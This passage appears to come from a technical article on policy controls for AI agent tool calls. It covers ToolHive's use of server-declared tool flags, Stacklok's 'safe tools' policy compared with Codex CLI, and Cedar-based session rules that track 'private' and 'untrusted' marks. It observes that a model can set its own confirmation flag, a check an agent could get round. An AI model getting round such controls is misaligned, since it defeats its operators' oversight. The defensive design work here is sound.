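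ToolHive takes the flags from the server's tool list, so the model can't change them the way it can set `confirm=true` in its call. The server's author can still change them, so the company should apply the `permit` rule only to servers it has reason to trust.

Stacklok also offers a broader "safe tools" policy, which permits read-only tools and tools that are both non-destructive and closed-world. Codex CLI's rule is similar, but Codex CLI asks the user about other tools, while ToolHive refuses calls to them and hides them from the model's list. Refusing avoids prompt fatigue, but the agent loses access to every harmless tool whose author never set the flags.

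A session rule also requires a record of what the agent read earlier. Cedar doesn't keep one because it decides each request separately, so the gateway has to keep the "private" and "untrusted" marks and send their current values with every request. The gateway should also treat a missing mark as on, since it may have lost its record if it restarted in the middle of a session.
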